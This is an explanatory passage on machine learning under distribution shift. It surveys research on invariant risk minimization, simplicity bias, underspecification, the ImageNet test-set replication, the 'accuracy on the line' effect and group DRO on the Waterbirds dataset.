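$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

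The gradient measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if all the scores were a little larger or smaller. If it would, the model isn't optimal there and receives a penalty weighted by λ.

The best predictor on the pooled data uses both features. It relies on colour too much for the first training set and too little for the second, so the gradients are 0.058 and −0.058, and the penalty, which is the squared gradient, is about 0.0033 in each. A predictor that uses only shape has no penalty, but its average logarithmic loss is 0.562, compared with 0.354 for the pooled predictor. The shape-only predictor therefore has the lower total only if λ is greater than (0.562 − 0.354)/0.0033, or a little over 60. With λ = 1, the penalty would make almost no difference.

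| Method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy in the training environments and gained about 50 in the test environment. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network trained without colour information, even though IRM's training did not specify that colour was the problem. But a developer who compared the models only on held-out images from the training environments would have rejected IRM.

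### How many environments IRM needs

Coloured MNIST has one unreliable feature and two training environments. Real images can have many more unreliable features, which may require more training environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM's solution carries over to new environments if the number of training environments grows with the number of input dimensions. They had no such proof for non-linear models, but two environments were often enough in their experiments.

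Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out the requirement more exactly. In their model, each example has core features, whose relation to the label never changes, and *d*<sub>e</sub> environmental features, whose average values for each label vary between environments. All features are normally distributed, and the amount of data is unlimited. If the input is a linear mixture of the features, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only core features when there are more than *d*<sub>e</sub> training environments; otherwise, it also uses environmental features.

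This happens because several unreliable features can add up to one that looks reliable. Suppose that at one hospital, X-rays of sick patients are on average 3 units brighter than those of healthy patients, and their markers are 1 unit wider. At a second hospital, they are 1 unit brighter and the markers are 3 units wider. Each feature's relation to the disease differs between the hospitals, but their sum is on average 4 units higher for sick patients at both. If the measurements vary independently and by the same amount everywhere, the best classifier that uses only the sum is the same at both hospitals. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and using it lowers the training loss.

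At a third hospital, sick patients' X-rays might be no brighter than those of healthy patients, but their markers might be 1 unit wider. The sum of brightness and marker width would then differ by only 1 unit between the two groups, and the classifier would overstate the evidence for disease. If this hospital had been among the training environments, no combination of the two features would have satisfied the constraint. Every new environment adds an equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and when there are more equations than environmental features, there is generally no solution. By this count, Coloured MNIST is an easy case, although its two colours don't follow a normal distribution.

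For non-linear models, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features for inputs close to those typical of a training environment and all features for everything else. Almost all training examples are of the first kind, so its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. But in a sufficiently different environment, nearly all examples are of the second kind, and the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed, it can be wrong almost every time. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such a predictor exists and scores well under IRMv1, but not that training would find it. The same results apply to several later alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in average loss between environments.

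*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles of the features in the coloured digits, so that colour had the stable relation to the label and the digit did not. IRMv1's failures were more evident in this version than in the original.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran Arjovsky and colleagues' code on digits with two possible colours for each label. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the training data into environments, while a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. We should expect IRM to give no improvement if the two labels had no colours in common, because colour would then identify the label perfectly in every environment. A classifier based on colour would be optimal in all of them and incur no penalty. The early COVID-19 collections had a similar problem,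 because every image from a given source had the same diagnosis.

Large comparisons of training methods have since tested IRM on photographs as well.

### When two features both fit the training data

In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. But sometimes two features each predict every training label, so a rule based on either has zero training error. Which rule a network learns then depends on the learning algorithm. For example, the network that sorted stars and moons by position could have sorted its training pictures equally well by shape.

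Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied such cases in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by joining handwritten MNIST digits to photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. Each image in the first class had a 0 above a car, and each image in the second had a 1 above a truck. A network could learn to classify the images by the digit, the vehicle, or both. The researchers trained four standard image-recognition networks on 50,000 of these combined images.

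All four networks reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half of the image they used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which broke its link to the label. Replacing the digits randomly shuffled the networks' scores between the two classes. Replacing the photographs left the scores almost unchanged, so the networks had ignored the vehicles. They could have learned to recognise the vehicles, because one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% after training on the photographs alone, although this also shows that the photographs were slightly less predictive than the digits.

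The researchers attributed this to **simplicity bias**, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules. It is hard to say how much simpler a digit is than a truck, so they also built datasets of points with 50 coordinates, where they could define simplicity precisely. A coordinate is simpler if a piecewise linear classifier needs fewer straight pieces to predict the label from it as well as possible. One piece is enough when all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" coordinate, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, and the classifier needs four pieces.

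When one coordinate was of the simplest kind and all the others were 5-slabs, several types of network relied only on the simple one, even when there were 249 others. After the researchers removed the simple coordinate, the same networks learned the 5-slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

Networks can learn a simple rule instead of a more accurate one, and this can lower their accuracy even without a distribution shift. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited a rule based on it to 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates was a 7-slab that predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used the simple coordinate and were right on 94% to 95% of new examples, although networks trained without it reached 100%. The researchers had tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings, and kept the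 networks that did best on validation data.

Two common remedies also failed on these datasets. Shah and colleagues combined the predictions of several independently trained networks, but the combined model still ignored all the complex coordinates. Networks they trained on deliberately altered examples (adversarial training) also ignored them all.

These results help explain why networks so often rely on shortcuts if, as Shah and colleagues hypothesised, shortcuts tend to be simpler than core features. A metal marker in the corner of an X-ray is plausibly simpler than the core feature, but simplicity bias would help wherever the core feature is simpler.

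The evidence also comes mostly from artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work used partly synthetic datasets because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. It gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Later experiments extended the digit-and-photograph test to ten classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that networks still relied mainly on the digits, even after longer training. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) made some progress towards a remedy by adding a training loss, the feature reconstruction regulariser, to make networks use the photographs as well as the digits.

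### What the XOR theorem proves

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn a simple shortcut and fail to learn a more complex rule that is always right. SGD, the standard way of training neural networks, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

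In their setting, each example is a list of *d* numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so a network has to learn how they combine. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share δ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise.

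The theorem is about a network with one hidden layer that trains on new examples at every step. It states that, with a probability approaching 1 as *d* grows, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. A shortage of data can't explain this failure, because the network has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

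The proof follows the weights through training. At first, the weights for the shortcut and the XOR rule both grow exponentially. But the shortcut gets a head start because it is related to the label on its own, while the first two numbers are useful only in combination. Soon the network's predictions depend entirely on the shortcut.

From then on, two effects hold back the XOR rule. First, the network already classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence, so these examples produce only tiny adjustments to the weights. Second, the shortcut now determines which hidden units are active. An active unit adds up its weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of the first two numbers can express XOR. To represent it, units would have to switch on and off in response to those two numbers.

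The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. Its most restrictive assumption is that δ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as *d* grows. The theorem holds only as *d* tends to infinity and for a training run of a certain length, and it can't be used to predict how a deep network will behave on a particular set of photographs.

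If the share of exceptions stays constant, the outcome may be different. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with *d* = 100, networks did learn XOR when exceptions were common enough. Some hidden units then specialised in the XOR rule and others in the shortcut, which the network never completely forgot. The researchers have no full proof for this case, but they analysed a simplified version with a single hidden unit. Once the weight for the shortcut has levelled off, the weight for the XOR rule grows exponentially at the rate

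$$R = 2\delta(1-\delta)\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

The rate is 0.40 for δ = 10%, 0.09 for δ = 1% and 0.014 for δ = 0.1%. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula predicts that it will overtake the shortcut after about 13, 59 and 404 units of time, where time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. In this simplified picture, a network trained on few exceptions would eventually learn the right rule, but its developers might stop training long before that.

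This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' result for the noisy coordinate, where exceptions were fairly common and the networks still didn't learn the complex features. One possible reason is that their networks were trained on the same examples many times. They classified 98% to almost 100% of these correctly, though the simple coordinate could account for only about 95%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. After that, learning a better rule would have reduced the training loss very little. The networks in the XOR setting couldn't memorise exceptions in this way because they were never trained on the same example twice.

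### Models with equal test accuracy that behave differently

Simplicity bias leads different networks to the same shortcut. But when the training data and the learning algorithm don't clearly favour one rule, chance can determine which rule a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can still behave differently under new conditions.

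They distinguish underspecification from structural failures such as the one in Coloured MNIST, where the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use colour, the spurious feature. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. In Coloured MNIST, preventing a model from using colour lowers the best possible accuracy in the training environments from 85% to 75%. When the procedure is underspecified, a model without the shortcut may do just as well on the held-out data, and the difficulty is getting the procedure to return that model.

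Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, how fast the disease spreads, and *D*, how many days people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, and case counts from this period determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 1.2 and *D* = 1. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of *D* they gave the fitting procedure.

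To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the photographs in ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday objects. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other images. They then tested all the copies on distorted versions of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

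| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard images, but the spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was about 24 times as large on pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on standard images also poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. Copies with similar accuracy could still make different errors. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

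Still, the random seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while individual copies typically differed from the average by two or three points. Picking the best of the 50 copies would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference (*P* = 0.007). Two copies predicted risk almost equally reliably for the familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability for the new one. A hospital that bought such a camera could therefore get a better or worse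 model depending on the random seed used in training, and the developers' usual test would not show which it had.

The experiments on text measured how much models relied on one shortcut, gender stereotypes. The researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for other professions, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so the models differed widely in how closely they followed gender stereotypes, even though only the random seeds had been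 changed.

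## New photographs for ImageNet's categories

In the X-ray and digit experiments, researchers could identify features that misled the models, such as a metal marker or the colour red. Accuracy can also fall when nobody can name such a feature. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for ImageNet by the same procedure its creators had used, and found that models were less accurate on them.

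Researchers collected the new photographs to check for a problem other than distribution shift. The field had compared models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. If teams had kept whichever designs happened to do well on those images, the published scores would be too high.

ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its creators searched sites such as Flickr for each category, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to pick out the photographs that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps. They limited their Flickr searches to photographs uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's and showed each candidate to at least ten workers, with instructions close to the originals. They then sampled ten photographs per category, 10,000 in all, and checked the labels by hand.

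Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
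| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Researchers also measure top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the best model scored 96% on the original photographs and 90% on the new ones. The best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89% on the original task, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

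### Chance, overfitting or different photographs

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *S* and *S*′ be the original and new test sets, *D* and *D*′ the distributions they came from, and *A* a model's accuracy:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The term *A*<sub>S</sub> − *A*<sub>D</sub> measures overfitting to the original test images, *A*<sub>D</sub> − *A*<sub>D′</sub> measures the effect of a distribution shift, and *A*<sub>D′</sub> − *A*<sub>S′</sub> measures chance variation in the new sample. Chance variation is too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point in either direction.

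Overfitting should have left a pattern. The designers of newer models had more years of results on the same images to learn from, so their gains should have shrunk on new photographs. But the researchers found the opposite:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. In a parallel experiment with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.7 points. These results do not rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally. The researchers also tried retuning the models and training them on part of the new test set, but neither explained the size of the drop.

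That left a difference between the photographs themselves. For each photograph, the researchers knew its **selection frequency**, the share of workers who had picked it for its category. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| How they sampled the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
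| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The photographs in all three sets were correctly labeled, but the choice of which ones to include changed accuracy by 14 points. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder than the original.

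*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers judged each photograph, so its selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The original test images had already passed one round of selection, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and included many poor examples. A Flickr candidate picked by eight out of ten workers was therefore more likely to have scored well by chance than an original image with the same score. As a result, the matched photographs were worse, on average, than the originals.

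In their simplified model, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the new test set follows the intended distribution, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here *n* is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the quality of the pool. If α and β are both 2, the share that resembles the pool is 29% with ten workers per photograph and 9% with 40.

The researchers then had 40 workers judge each photograph. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this difference, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Another correction method left 4.6 points. The slope of the line fell to 1.01 (± 0.09), so an improvement on the original photographs no longer came with a larger one on the new photographs, but there was still no clear sign of overfitting.

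A low selection frequency means that workers often passed over a photograph, but it doesn't identify the feature that misled the models. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, colour filters and unusual poses as possible causes and left the question open. Whatever the cause, it seems to affect models more than people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to label the images. On the 590 categories of objects, these labellers beat the best model by 4% on the original test set and by 11% on the new one.

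### Why the models fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how the linear relation could arise. Suppose the difficulty of the photographs in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A model with skill *s* classifies a photograph of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

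$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The inverse function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, known as the probit, converts accuracy into a number that rises linearly with skill. On this scale, models' accuracies on one test set form a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on another. If the new photographs are harder on average but equally varied, every model's score falls by the same amount. The ImageNet results come close to this. PNASNet fell by 0.36 on the probit scale, AlexNet by 0.31 and the Fisher vector model by 0.32.

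In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the relation holds for other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and used *R*² to measure how well a straight line fitted the models' probit accuracies. An *R*² of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Training data | Changed conditions | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
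| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, with photographs taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel noise | 0.44 |

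In the cases with a precise fit that they examined further, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this, because it only limits how much higher the error can be under new conditions and allows any pattern within that limit.

The line is compatible with the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that copies of a network with nearly equal test accuracy behaved differently on distorted images. Their copies differed by about a tenth of a point on the standard test, while Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed by tens of points. A line can fit that wide range well and be little help in predicting how near-identical copies will differ.

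Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simplified setting, where the shift moves the average of each class in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction any one linear classifier uses, so the move barely affects the classifier. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the models learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates this assumption because it changes a feature the models learned to use.

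### Effective robustness and the first image-text models

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on new photographs does not show that a training method makes models robust to distribution shift. Researchers therefore measure **effective robustness**, which is how far a model's score is above the line for models trained only on in-distribution data. For example, the ImageNet line predicts 1.11 × 80% − 20.2% = 68.6% on the new photographs for a model that scores 80% on the original test set. If the model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 4.4 percentage points. A model that scores 85% on the original test set and 74% on the new photographs is better on both, but its effective robustness is about zero.

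Pretraining on other data sometimes helps by this measure. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images. The networks became more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line.

Image-text models such as CLIP made it possible to skip task-specific training. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each category. It therefore has less opportunity to learn patterns peculiar to one benchmark. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version of its test set, and the models were slightly above the usual line. ImageNet networks used without any CIFAR-10 training were further above it, though they still did worse on the rebuilt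 set than on the original. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from training on the original data and partly from the new images being harder.

The advantage is hard to measure for models trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that such datasets are so varied that they may include the kinds of images used for testing. A model that does well on sketches may have seen many sketches in training. Later image-text models still made errors that researchers traced to spurious correlations. On a benchmark of such cases, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a top accuracy of 37.9%.

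### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no precise line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new one. The line for CIFAR-10 also no longer held when they added random noise to the images. It held again (*R*² = 0.93) when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, as their theory predicted.

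The relation can also reverse, as it did in Coloured MNIST, where ordinary training did best in the training environments and worst in the test environment. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the relation negative. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on details unrelated to the correct one, and those details may change in new data.

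Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a clean line reveals a weakness of the benchmarks, rather than showing that spurious correlations rarely do much harm in practice. They derived the conditions a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had a line, so they did not meet the conditions.

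Coloured MNIST can show why a shift might fail to expose a shortcut. Suppose colour agreed with the label for 78% of the test images instead of 10%. The best predictor for the training data, which follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, would fall from 85% accuracy to 78%. A model that used only shape would score 75%. The model with the shortcut would still score higher on both tests, so the benchmark would give no reason to prefer the model that used shape.

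A clean line suggests that a benchmark is a poor test of reliance on spurious features, but a benchmark without one isn't necessarily a good test. For example, the line for noisy CIFAR-10 images broke down without any known shortcut.

A rise in average accuracy can also hide a fall on some of the images. If a new model gains 20 points on 60% of the test images and loses 10 points on the other 40%, its overall accuracy still rises by 8 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test images. A search like this could find some subsets by chance, so it matters that the images in them also had recognisable content in common.

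### Ordinary training against specialised methods

The choice of benchmark also affects which training method looks best. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a collection of datasets called DomainBed to compare ordinary training (ERM) with methods designed for new domains. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM came out ahead when researchers implemented and tuned it carefully. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that DomainBed is one of the two collections in which Salaudeen and Koyejo's team found many datasets with a clean line. ERM's success on DomainBed is therefore good evidence about shifts of that kind, but weaker evidence about shifts that reverse a shortcut.

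Jeon and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 26 methods and more than 100,000 trained models. They also combined several shifts at once. In photographs of faces, for example, they could make hair colour predict the label in the training data and leave out everyone who was smiling. They created 33 settings for each of five datasets, 9 with a single shift and 24 with a combination. Three datasets with natural shifts brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test data.

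Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. Simple data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, for example with changed colours or a slight rotation, gave the best overall results. This doesn't fully support plain ERM, because augmentation uses human knowledge about which changes leave the label intact. Only 11 of the 26 entries were specialised training methods. The rest were standard network designs, augmentations and image-text models used without further training.

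Specialised methods can do much better than ERM when a benchmark contains a strong spurious correlation. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains of 6.6 to 49.5 points over ERM on three such benchmarks. Its method used a small number of unlabelled images from the test conditions, which ERM did not have. Several older methods with access to such images still did worse than ERM.

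### When a non-causal feature helps

If ERM does well because it uses every feature, some of the features that specialised methods discard must be useful. Nastl and Hardt found that, across 16 tabular datasets, models using all the features predicted better under new conditions than models using only likely causes of the outcome. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to **hidden confounding**, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments.

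Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, but the records omit how sick each patient was. At a hospital with mild cases, doses of 1 and 2 units lead to recovery rates of 80% and 85%. At a hospital with severe cases, doses of 3 and 4 units lead to rates of 60% and 65%. Each extra unit raises the recovery rate by 5 points at both hospitals, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data falls by 7 points per unit. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

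Now suppose the records show who arrived by ambulance. The ambulance has no effect on recovery, but severe cases are more likely to come in one. With this feature, a model can partly separate the effect of the dose from that of the illness. In a simulation with the same structure, Reddy and colleagues found that adding such a feature improved predictions in new environments. IRM and two similar methods, which had only the original feature, learned a relation with the wrong sign.

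Their results on real data are less clear. The table gives average accuracy under new conditions on eight datasets, including records of food stamps and hospital readmission. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the neural network are trained in the ordinary way. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst training environment, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments.

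| Method | Causal features | Plus arguably causal ones | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement came from adding features that may well be causes. Adding the rest helped two methods and hurt three. The researchers averaged over five random choices of settings, which probably put IRM at a disadvantage, since it needed a large penalty weight to work even on Coloured MNIST.

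The theory in the 2025 preprint has a gap as well. Write *I* for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, φ for a model's features, *Y* for the label and *E* for the environment. The chain rule of information theory requires that

$$I(\varphi; E \mid Y) - I(\varphi; E) = I(Y; E \mid \varphi) - I(Y; E)$$

The proof assumes that one side is at least zero and the other at most zero. Both must then be exactly zero, which hidden confounding does not guarantee. The preprint's measurements of concept shift are also doubtful, because seven of the eight values are close to 2, while a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit. The drug example does not depend on either result, so hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation for ERM's success, but the preprint does not establish how often it is the reason.

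### No region to mask

An explanation penalty is one way to stop a model from using a shortcut. It is an extra training loss that grows when the model relies on parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant, using a mask. People could mask the metal markers in an X-ray, but it is not clear what they would mask in ImageNet. If small objects or unusual poses caused the drop in accuracy, they couldn't mask the objects, because the model needs them to classify the photograph. If colour filters caused it, there would be no separate part to mask, because a filter covers the whole photograph. They could mask the backgrounds, but nobody has shown that backgrounds caused the drop.

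Masking a feature only because it doesn't cause the outcome can also do harm. A doctor might reasonably mark the ambulance as irrelevant to recovery, and the model would then lose its only clue to how sick the patient was. Data augmentation requires less specific knowledge. People only need to know that a slightly darker copy of a dog photograph still shows a dog, not why a model fails on the photograph.

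## Birds photographed against land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of bird images in which the background is the part that misleads models. This makes the source of the error easy to identify, whereas nobody could point to the part of the new ImageNet photographs that misled models.

The pictures in the Waterbirds dataset are composites. The researchers cut birds out of photographs from a collection that records each bird's outline, then pasted them onto other backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious feature.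 Each combination of label and background is a **group**.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

### What the average hides

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on these images in the ordinary way (ERM). Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its **worst-group accuracy**, meaning its accuracy in the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%.

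A rule that ignores the bird and labels everything in front of water a waterbird, and everything else a landbird, is right for the two large groups and wrong for the two small ones. Its average accuracy is (3,498 + 1,057)/4,795 = 95.0%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The network's average accuracy was only 2.3 points higher. Waterbirds on land are so rare that a model could get all of them wrong and lose just 1.2 points of average accuracy.

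The average reflects accuracy in use only if the groups are as common there as they were in training. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which let the researchers measure accuracy more reliably for groups that were small in the training data. They then calculated the average by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Without this weighting, the rule that uses only the background would score 50%.

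The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

### Training for the worst group

**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group. If θ stands for the network's weights and *L*<sub>g</sub> for the average loss in group *g*, the objective is

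$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The two versions are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The second version is easier to use in training, since the group weights *q* can change gradually. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm repeats four steps:

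1. Draw a group at random, then draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

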